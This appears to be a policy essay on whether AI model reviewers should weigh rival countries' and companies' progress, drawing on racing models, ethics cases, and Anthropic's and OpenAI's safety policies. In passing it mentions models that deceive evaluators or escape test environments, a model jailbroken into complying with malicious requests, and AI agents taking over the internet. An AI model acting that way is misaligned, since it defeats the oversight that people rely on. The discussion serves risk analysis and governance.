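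Withholding a model does not keep its methods secret. Another Epoch AI analysis describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, from limited public information within seven months of its release. Just learning that something is possible can persuade competitors to work on it. A spy could also steal the unreleased model.

Stopping training affects rivals differently because the frontier stops moving while they approach it. The estimate of a year to catch up assumes such a halt by all American developers. Limits on training short of a halt would reduce the lead by less. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so the Institute for Progress in effect counts each doubling as a little over three months of lead. At that rate, American developers who gave up half their computing power would eventually lose a little over three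 months, rather than half of their lead.

A much tighter limit could use up most of the lead. One AI Futures Project proposal would leave developers about 5% of their computing power for making models more capable. If they now use half, this would be a tenfold cut, and the sixteenfold advantage would fall to less than twofold, which is worth only about two months of lead before any copying. The project assumes that safety research would add some progress as a by-product, so the loss would be smaller. It also proposes that the US speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent.

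One advantage of stopping training over withholding release is that nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services. If they race to build a very powerful system, China could have it soon afterwards. The companies might keep a larger lead if they built more slowly and improved their security first.

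### Whether refusal makes the rival more dangerous

Refusing to approve an American model gives Chinese developers no extra chips or researchers, so their own system probably would not arrive sooner. They might attract the American developer's disappointed customers and investors. According to ChinaTalk, American companies would lose revenue if they delayed releases, but the money would not necessarily go to Chinese companies. The Chinese government might also spend more if it saw a chance to take the lead. A reviewer should ask for evidence of these effects before approving a dangerous model.

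Refusal is more likely to raise the danger by leaving other people less prepared. Suppose an American model can find security holes in common software, and a Chinese model with the same ability is seven months away. If the reviewer refuses the American model outright, the holes may still be open when the Chinese model arrives. This is a much stronger argument for giving software maintainers early access than for a general release.

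People who make this argument often assume that the rival is less careful. China has had binding rules on public AI services since 2023, and regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. Its newest safety framework lists the risk that models will deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments, but it is nonbinding guidance, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, says in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political and social content. So Chinese companies face real regulation, but mostly of risks other than the ones a frontier reviewer worries about.

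Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models. Users can then remove the safeguards, so misuse may be harder to control than with a similar American model that runs on its developer's servers. This favours approving the American model only if approval would lead fewer people to use the Chinese model or make its developer more careful.

The rival might instead slow down too, though the early signs are poor. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American developers to slow their progress, the state newspaper China Daily called the suggestion a "self-serving bid for profit". But Kendra Schaefer, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously and is planning a good deal of regulation, but rejects the premise that Chinese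 progress is the problem. A reviewer who refused approval could not count on China to do the same, but shouldn't assume that China can't be persuaded to be more cautious.

### The three assumptions behind racing

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) examines a broader version of the argument, that governments should cut AI safety rules to stay ahead of their rivals. He finds that it depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a temporary gain in speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules materially slow developers down, and that being first adds more security than rushing takes away. A government that kept its safety rules but approved one risky model to protect its lead would need much the same assumptions to justify the approval.

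Abiri's main evidence against a lasting lead is that test scores have converged. On a website where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power. He attributes the convergence to falling costs, open publication, and researchers who take their knowledge to new employers.

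Test scores can make models look closer in ability than they are, because a test stops distinguishing between models once they all do well on it. The gap on one widely used knowledge test fell from 17.5 points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later, but Epoch still found that Chinese models trailed by months.

The strongest argument that America's lead will last is that its advantage in chips keeps renewing it. The AI Futures Project argues that the gap is on course to stay the same size, since Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025 and export controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for them. Anthropic goes further, arguing that democracies could have a commanding lead by 2028 if governments tightened controls on chips and disrupted distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both policies, although that doesn't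 make its argument wrong.

The United States could therefore stay ahead for years even if rivals matched each new ability within months. In both of these accounts, the lead comes mainly from chips, which the country would still have if it refused to approve a model. This makes the lead less fragile than people who oppose any delay think.

**Rules that slow work.** The best evidence for this assumption comes from China. Sheehan says companies held back releases for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. A delay that long would use up most of a seven-month lead if it applied to training as well as release. Rules can also burden small companies most, as Abiri concedes they did with small American banks after the financial crisis.

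He replies that well-designed rules can speed companies up. In Britain, new financial firms that joined a supervised testing scheme got authorisation 40% faster than under the regulator's usual process. The FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the agency charge companies fees. The review that once delayed Chinese AI developers now usually takes only weeks.

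These examples compare a good review with a slower one, so they don't show that a good review is faster than none. They also concern rules that companies can satisfy. A quick, predictable review makes asking for approval less burdensome, but a developer who is turned down is still held back for as long as the refusal lasts. The examples are therefore stronger evidence for having a review than for any particular refusal.

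**Security from being first.** David Sacks, when he was President Trump's AI adviser, argued that "every month counts" because the US is only six to nine months ahead, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Abiri argues instead that a lead of a few months is not worth giving up safety for. Who is right depends on what a country could do in those months.

A lead is most useful if the country uses it to protect itself. For example, it could repair its software before rivals can attack it, or negotiate from a stronger position. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead partly to buy more time for managing risks. But a government that approves every model to avoid losing a month of its lead never uses that time to manage risks. Losing power relative to a rival may also be a danger in its own right, and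 a government that believes this will value a lead more highly.

Abiri objects that racing spreads the dangers a country hopes to escape. Its rivals soon acquire the same abilities, criminals and terrorists can acquire them too, and the country's own developers may build systems they cannot control. The objection is strongest for dangers that cross borders. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, being the first country to have it offers little protection unless the country uses the time to prepare. A lead is more valuable against a hostile army, because the country with the better system may be able to deter an attack.

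### George's job and the reviewer's

Even if all the premises are true, someone may think it wrong to do a dangerous thing that somebody worse would otherwise do. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed such a case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist in poor health with a young family, and he can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes these weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will pursue the research more eagerly.

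Someone who judged acts only by their results would tell George to take the job. Williams objected that following this advice would mean setting aside George's opposition to the weapons, which is part of what he has built his life around, because of what another man would do. Williams held that people have a special responsibility for their own actions that they don't have for the actions of others.

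A public reviewer has less claim to this defence. A reviewer acts for the people whom either decision could hurt, and they would have reason to complain if the reviewer let a greater danger grow to avoid personal involvement in a lesser one. The duties of the office, rather than personal convictions like George's, can still give the reviewer a reason to disregard rivals. If the law limits the review to the model's own risk, the reviewer should leave rivals out even when counting them would favour approval, because the legislature has kept that judgment for itself or given it to someone else.

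George's situation is also simpler because there is only one job, and by taking it he keeps the keener man out. Approving an American model does not stop a Chinese company from building its own, and the world may end up with both. The cases would be closer if the approved model displaced the rival, for example by winning the customers whose money pays for the rival's research. George also hears about the other candidate from a colleague who is worried about the man's enthusiasm, whereas a reviewer may hear about the rival from a developer who stands to gain from approval.

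Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He accepted that if someone else would do the same thing with the same results, those results give a person no reason to hold back. But he thought people reached that conclusion too easily because they overlooked side effects, such as how one person's refusal influences others. A country that refuses a model may make it easier for other governments to refuse similar ones, while approving it because of a rival gives that rival an excuse to do the same.

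Glover dealt separately with the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined 100 bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit could say he harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model adds only slightly to the world's risk is still responsible for that addition, and so is the reviewer who approves the model.

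Two governments can also make the replacement argument about each other. If each approves a dangerous model because the other will build one, each helps make the other's first premise true. A national reviewer may not be able to change this by refusing alone, but an international body could refuse both models if it could check that neither country kept building in secret.

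## Falling behind as a security hazard

A government that wants a model approved because of a rival may fear two things. The rival's system might escape its developer's control and hurt people everywhere, including in the rival's own country, so every government has reason to prevent this. Or the system might work as intended and give the rival the power to coerce other states. Coercion depends on relative power, so a change that makes one country less secure makes another more secure.

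In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower AI progress so that safety work can catch up, but he also fears Chinese AI projects. In a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes and disputes in *The Race to What?*, Amodei writes that these projects will run risks that American companies are carefully preventing. He adds that even without an accident, a Chinese lead would let them "militarily dominate democracies", perhaps with AI-controlled drones.

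A government's reaction to news that a rival's AI system was perfectly safe would show whether it feared an accident or coercion. It would be relieved if it feared an accident, but more worried if it feared coercion, because a reliable system is a better weapon. A government with both fears might therefore want to share safety methods with its rival to prevent accidents, but withhold them to avoid making the rival's system a better weapon.

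### The American and Chinese security cases

President Trump summarized the American case when he said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. The slogan doesn't explain how a better model gives one country power over another. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, describes several of the steps.

The clearest example is software security. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to a model called Mythos Preview, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Anthropic also expects that within weeks a government could put into use a model that is better at aiming weapons or steering drones, whereas a navy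 needs years to build a ship. A leading model could also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, extending a lead in AI to other technologies.

Anthropic also worries about the people who live under the leading state. Authoritarian rulers have always needed human enforcers to watch and punish people, which has limited their control. AI could do that work instead. China already uses facial recognition and mass data collection in Xinjiang, and Anthropic expects frontier models to make such surveillance cheaper and more pervasive there and in countries that import the technology.

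Falling behind could endanger a state even without a war or a reckless rival. If one state could shut down its neighbours' power grids and they could not do the same in return, it could win disputes over trade or territory by threat alone. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, goes further and predicts that superintelligence will give a military advantage perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons.

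Bauschard replies that a country whose AI scores well on tests still has to find minerals, build factories and train engineers before it has drones. He argues that anyone who fears a Chinese lead should therefore explain which ability it concerns, how large it is and how long it would last. This argument is strong for drones but much weaker for cyberattacks, which need no factories. Bauschard also finds it contradictory to warn that AI may escape human control while assuming that it will obey Beijing. But Amodei fears domination only if Chinese projects keep control of their AI, so he doesn't need to assume that they will.

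Chinese officials make a similar complaint about American power. Just after Amodei called for continued limits on chip sales to China, a top security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In response to American complaints about distillation, the Commerce Ministry said the United States was trying to monopolize the industry. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

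These officials also see another country's lead as a threat because of what that country can do with it, though they complain of obstruction rather than attack. The threat may even look less hypothetical from Beijing, since Washington already decides which advanced American chips Chinese companies can buy.

### The security dilemma

Two governments can reach this position without either wanting to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained how in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states arm in response, and the first state may end up no safer than before. Jervis compared the problem to a stag hunt, in which the hunters catch the stag only if they all hold their positions, but each may chase a passing rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay. Likewise, states that would all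 prefer restraint can arm because they doubt one another.

According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade, so a state that builds one alarms its neighbours very little. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and both kinds of weapon look alike. A state that arms for protection then looks the same as one preparing to strike, and its neighbours may not dare to wait until they know which it is.

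Frontier models are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. Firefox's makers used Mythos Preview to find bugs so they could fix them, but an attacker would look for the same bugs. A foreign government that sees a new data centre can't tell which use its owner intends. It is less clear whether attack has the advantage. Once maintainers have fixed their software, an attacker with the same model will find fewer holes, so defenders may do well if they get access first. Countries that are slow to install fixes would gain less from early access.

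Chip controls are an example of this dilemma. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The controls can therefore seem purely protective to US officials, but they look like containment to Chinese officials. A natural response is for China to spend more on its own chips and models, which US officials may then take as proof that the controls were needed.

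### One member's gain and another's loss

An international reviewer would have both governments as members. Suppose each country submits a model, and each model adds 3 units of expected harm from accidents in each country (all numbers here are invented). Each model also shifts power, which lowers its own country's expected harm from coercion by 5 units and raises the other country's by 5.

| Models approved | Change in harm to the United States | Change in harm to China | Change in total harm |
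|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| American only | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 6 |
| Chinese only | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 12 |

A national reviewer who counts only harm to their own country will approve that country's model whatever the other country does. For the United States, approval lowers harm from 0 to −2 if China refuses its own model, and from 8 to 6 if China approves it. China's calculation is the same. When both approve, each country bears 6 more units of harm than if both had refused, and neither has gained any power.

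An international body would repeat this mistake if it accepted each member's security claim in turn. It might credit the American model with 5 units in March and the Chinese model with 5 units in June, even though the second approval undoes the shift in power that justified the first. If the body instead counts harm to every member equally, the shifts in power cancel and only the accidents remain, as in the last column. Real shifts would not cancel exactly, because being coerced may hurt a country more than being able to coerce others protects it. But that would be a reason to avoid large shifts in either direction, not to favour one member.

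The body would need a reason for crediting only one side that the other side could accept, and the obvious candidates all favour someone. Preserving the present balance would protect the American lead, aiming at parity would favour Chinese models until they caught up, and favouring the first applicant would reward haste. Amodei's own limit has the same defect. Kumari reports his view that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects could overtake them if they slowed further. If every country adopted this rule, the leader could use its lead to work on safety, but a country that was behind could not slow down at all.

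The body could still count the security effects that its members share. Repairs to a widely used browser protect people in both China and the United States, and a war would hurt both countries. Both would also suffer from the loss of control that Amodei fears, in which a swarm of AI agents takes over the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, urged American and Chinese officials to discuss their shared concern about loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development.

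Amodei's ideas for agreements with China also begin with shared dangers. They range from tests for acute risks and bans on certain dangerous uses to limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He thinks a broad limit on the pace of development would be much harder to achieve, because each side could gain enormously by cheating.

### Whether some leads are better for the world

Supporters of an American lead can reply that the two sides' claims are not equivalent. Voters can remove a democratic government that abuses its power, and courts and newspapers can expose the abuse. A lead for a government that uses AI to silence its own citizens may be worse for nearly everyone, including those citizens. On this view, the shifts in power in the table should not cancel, because 5 units of power would do more harm in one country's hands than in the other's.

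This is a serious argument, and an approval body that ignored it could treat dominance by a dictatorship as no worse than dominance by a democracy. But how a government treats its citizens is only partial evidence of how it will treat foreigners. A lead may also outlast the government that won it, or belong to a person or company instead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, lists that kind of concentration of power among the main risks of AI. Countries outside the contest have reason to fear whichever side leads, and Kumari notes that they may have little influence over rules that Washington and Beijing shape.

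Members would also dispute the ranking. Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China would not join a body whose standard treated Chinese power as the more dangerous kind, and without China the body could not review the models that most worry the Americans. A group of democracies could adopt such a standard, because its members might agree on whose lead they feared, and so could a national reviewer, which answers to one country's citizens.

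Anthropic also makes a version of the argument that does not depend on a country's form of government. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of last year, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The US government's testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. An international body could run the tests itself if China disputed results from an American agency.

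A reviewer already measures how easily people can misuse a model when assessing the model's own risk, and a careless developer from any country would score badly on that measure. If approval relied on it, reviewers would no longer need to count anyone's lead in a model's favor.

### Sabotage before dominance

A lead might also make a country less secure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state close to dominance in AI invites sabotage. Its rivals would expect it either to become able to overpower them soon or to lose control of its system, and they could not safely accept either outcome. They could respond with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such a project is easier to sabotage than to protect. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter states from trying for dominance,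 and call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Bauschard cites a similar warning from a 2025 report by FP Analytics. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AI with human-level general abilities, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort while it still could. Anthropic, by contrast, describes an overwhelming American advantage as a powerful deterrent to aggression.

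Both could be right about different moments. A country that already has an overwhelming advantage may deter attack, while one that is about to gain it gives rivals a reason to attack first. Nobody has seen either situation with AI. A rival considering sabotage would also have to accept the risk of retaliation and notice in time that a project was close to success, which is hard when most of the progress is in software.

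A model that keeps a country from falling behind might make it safer, but a later model that brings the country close to dominance might provoke a rival to attack. A reviewer therefore cannot always count a model's contribution to a lead in its favour. An international body could consider the danger of such a conflict without taking sides, since both countries would suffer from it, but it would have little evidence for estimating its probability.

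### When every developer counts its rivals

Economists and philosophers have modelled what happens when each competitor adjusts its pace to the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by skimping on safety. The more the winner skimps, the more likely a disaster becomes. The danger grows with the number of teams and with how much each dislikes losing to the others.

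More surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other's abilities, since a team that is slightly behind can see what it might gain by cutting back on safety. An international reviewer would collect that information, so it would have a reason to keep each applicant's results from its competitors.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three companies. As in Gan's work on pauses, the companies pass through a dangerous period of development that ends when AI outperforms top human experts. Each company devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and decides how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any company wipes out all three. If none occurs, one company wins a large commercial prize. Arriving early improves a company's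 chance of winning but does not guarantee it. A company one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

Each company compares the gain from arriving a month sooner with the safety it would give up. It slows down by another month only if:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

V is how much a month's delay reduces the total hazard. N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, 0.5. κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, about 7.5%. With three companies, the right-hand side is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or roughly 8.3%. The discount rate is multiplied by three because a company that speeds up endangers all three but counts only its own loss. The second term exists only because each company hopes to take the prize from the others.

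A common rule would set the same research share for every company to maximise their combined value. Somebody wins the prize at any pace, so the second term disappears, just as shifts in power cancel when an international body adds up harm to all its members. The rule also counts the danger to all three companies. Under this rule, delay is worthwhile whenever V is at least 0.25%, a thirty-third of the level that racing companies require.

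| Arrangement | Computing power for research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, with no advantage to arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
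| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule cuts research almost to nothing, but the companies still finish in under six years because their computing power doubles every six months. By the end, 0.06% of it is more than everything they had at the start. The last row is closer to what a government might accept, and its benefit is correspondingly smaller.

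If only one company cuts its research to 0.06%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. The company's rivals also slow down, from 50% to 35%, whereas people often predict that they would speed up to take advantage. Gan notes that their response depends on the size of the prize. Had they stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 61%, so most of the improvement comes from having one fewer company racing. In the model, then, if a reviewer can halt only one developer, doing so has a useful but limited benefit.

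Open publication would also end the race in the model. If all three companies published their discoveries at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But foreign competitors, which Gan leaves out, would also get the discoveries, so a government that feared falling behind would probably reject open publication.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, to have an internal team check that monitoring, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple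 AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not limit speed. Each company gains as much as before from getting ahead, so in the model all three still devote half their computing power to research. A voluntary promise to slow down would also fail, because each company would do better by breaking it.

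The accord could still make development safer. Gan tests this by raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6%, slightly lower than when one company almost stops its research. It would fall further if the companies did not respond to the extra safety by devoting 75% of their computing power to making models more capable. If the companies also follow a common rule on speed, the chance is 4.1%. The accord does not require companies to spend more on safety, so the 25% illustrates what audits might lead to and is not a forecast.

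Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its speed. If the companies agreed on a speed among themselves, they might also break competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. An approval body with legal authority over all the developers could set a common limit without requiring competitors to negotiate one.

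### How far Gan's results depend on the inputs

As in Gan's work on pauses, the 18 months and the 75% are judgments rather than measurements. Gan also did not measure how strongly companies respond to the prize. The model assumes that racing companies devote half their computing power to research, then sets κ to the value that would lead them to do so. It therefore cannot prove that competition causes the race. Gan does show that if the danger were really 75%, impatience and indifference to other companies' losses would be too weak to explain so fast a race.

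Competition matters less when the danger is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12%, the companies would race at least as hard as Gan assumes even if arriving first brought no advantage, because each would see too little danger to justify waiting. Someone who accepts the surveyed AI researchers' median of 5 to 10% should therefore expect companies to hurry even without competition, and expect a smaller benefit from making them slow down.

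Like Gan's model of pauses, this one assumes that safety research works. If it didn't, companies would not slow down even under a common rule. The common rule may not be best for the public, because it maximises the companies' combined value and leaves out both the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefits customers lose while they wait for better models.

Applying the model to governments requires further assumptions. States compete for relative power instead of a commercial prize, and a government that fears for its survival may value that power far more than a company values market share, which would make the race faster. But each company in the model picks one pace and keeps to it, whereas governments can watch each other and respond. A government may hold back if it expects its rival to do the same and knows that the rival would respond quickly if it sped up.

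## What current AI rules say about rivals and benefits

Developers had to decide how to treat careless rivals before governments did. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish safety policies in which some of their promises depend on what competitors do. These policies are voluntary and each company judges its own models, but for anyone drafting an approval standard, they are a better guide to handling rivals than the American or European rules.

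### Why Anthropic gave up its absolute test

Anthropic used to hold itself to something close to an absolute test. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level. The first version, from 2023, also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. A footnote in the 2025 version already made an exception for rivals. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, because the risk Anthropic added would then be small.

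Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, explains the change. Anthropic argues that the total danger depends on every developer, so a careful company that pauses alone could leave the world less safe. "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

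The policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The lists differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a system make a strong argument that neither the model nor its stolen weights will make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of its AI development and improve the tests of its safeguards. It says it cannot guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

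Anthropic's reasoning is a version of the claim that a rival would build the model anyway, with the added point that stopping would mean losing a careful company's safety research. That loss is real if the research depends on having frontier models. But the argument also depends on competitors carrying on much as before, and in Gan's race model they slowed down when one company nearly stopped.

### What Anthropic must report and who decides

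Anthropic must publish a risk report on its models every three to six months. For each kind of threat, it must assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

Anthropic must then explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. This is a net test, but the company does not commit to a unit of measurement, a minimum margin or a method for comparing a disease cured with a weapon built, so readers can follow its reasoning but can't predict the result.

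Anthropic has to do more if it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by the risk that other systems pose anyway. It must then describe:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment;
- the benefits of keeping its models or advancing the frontier;
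- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that oversees the company. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve it explicitly.

The second approval is useful because it brings in people who did not build the model. The list of benefits is weaker because it includes Anthropic's ability to contribute to safety research and policy. A company that counts its own influence as a public benefit has a reason to approve almost any model that keeps it competitive. The policy defines a marginal argument as one about risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. If competitors hurry because of Anthropic's own releases, some of their risk is avoidable, and Anthropic should leave it out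 of the comparison.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one part of Anthropic's August report with access to unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low. Anthropic therefore did not need to rely on the risk posed by its rivals when assessing the threat from automated R&D.

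### When Anthropic promises to wait

An appendix to Anthropic's policy sets out three situations in which competitors affect what the company must do. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must show or know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
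| Competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could add it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

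None of these promises covers a close race against a careless competitor, the case that people who worry about racing fear most. The second promise also stops applying if just one competitor with a highly capable model is careless. Anthropic can also continue if it is uncertain about a competitor, because both promises to delay require clear or strong evidence before they apply.

The first situation may soon matter. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. According to a document dated the previous day, Anthropic's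 newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met it. Both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall progress.

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, although Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR calculated that the company's private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier pace, just short of a doubling. If a highly capable model is now imminent, Anthropic's promise to wait depends on whether it has a clear lead. It probably doesn't have one. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

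Anthropic may change the policy again. It said in its filings that it was considering an update to preserve human control over frontier model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

### Anthropic's defence and its critics

Amodei defended Anthropic's general approach in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons against stopping or pausing AI development: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and Amodei believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. He does want to slow down, and he thinks a careful company can improve others by example, since they copy safety practices that help Anthropic recruit.

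In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi wants Amodei to separate these reasons by saying whether he would support an indefinite pause that every relevant developer joined. If he would, his objection is about rivals, and an international agreement could address it. Otherwise, he must think the benefits and the prospect of safe development are reason enough not to pause, and should argue for that directly. A reviewer could usefully ask the same question of a developer who cites both China and lost cures. thezvi also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident that AI can be built safely, or how he would notice if he were wrong.

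Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticises the policy more directly. He lists it among the reasons to doubt Anthropic, because the company gave up its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't show the risk is acceptable. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and filtering biological content aggressively. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a good deal.

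Amodei's examples are evidence of how Anthropic has behaved, but Calvin's complaint is about what it must do in future. Anthropic has said on its policy page since April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, even where the policy doesn't require it (Anthropic, 2026). In November it used that freedom to postpone the training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and it moved more than 100 extra employees to safety work. Mathur reports that no incident prompted the decision. But a company under more commercial pressure could use the same freedom to carry on.

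Anthropic writes that the industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided whether developers' safety arguments were adequate, and it does not claim that its own policy is the best arrangement. Amodei's November proposals for legislation go further and would let regulators block a release or internal training if the risk was unacceptable.

### OpenAI's four conditions

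OpenAI still has a rule that looks absolute, with an exception for rivals. Its framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risk before deploying it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes, and the same duty applies during development. The exception appears in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it:

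1. rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has actually changed;
2. publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
3. assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

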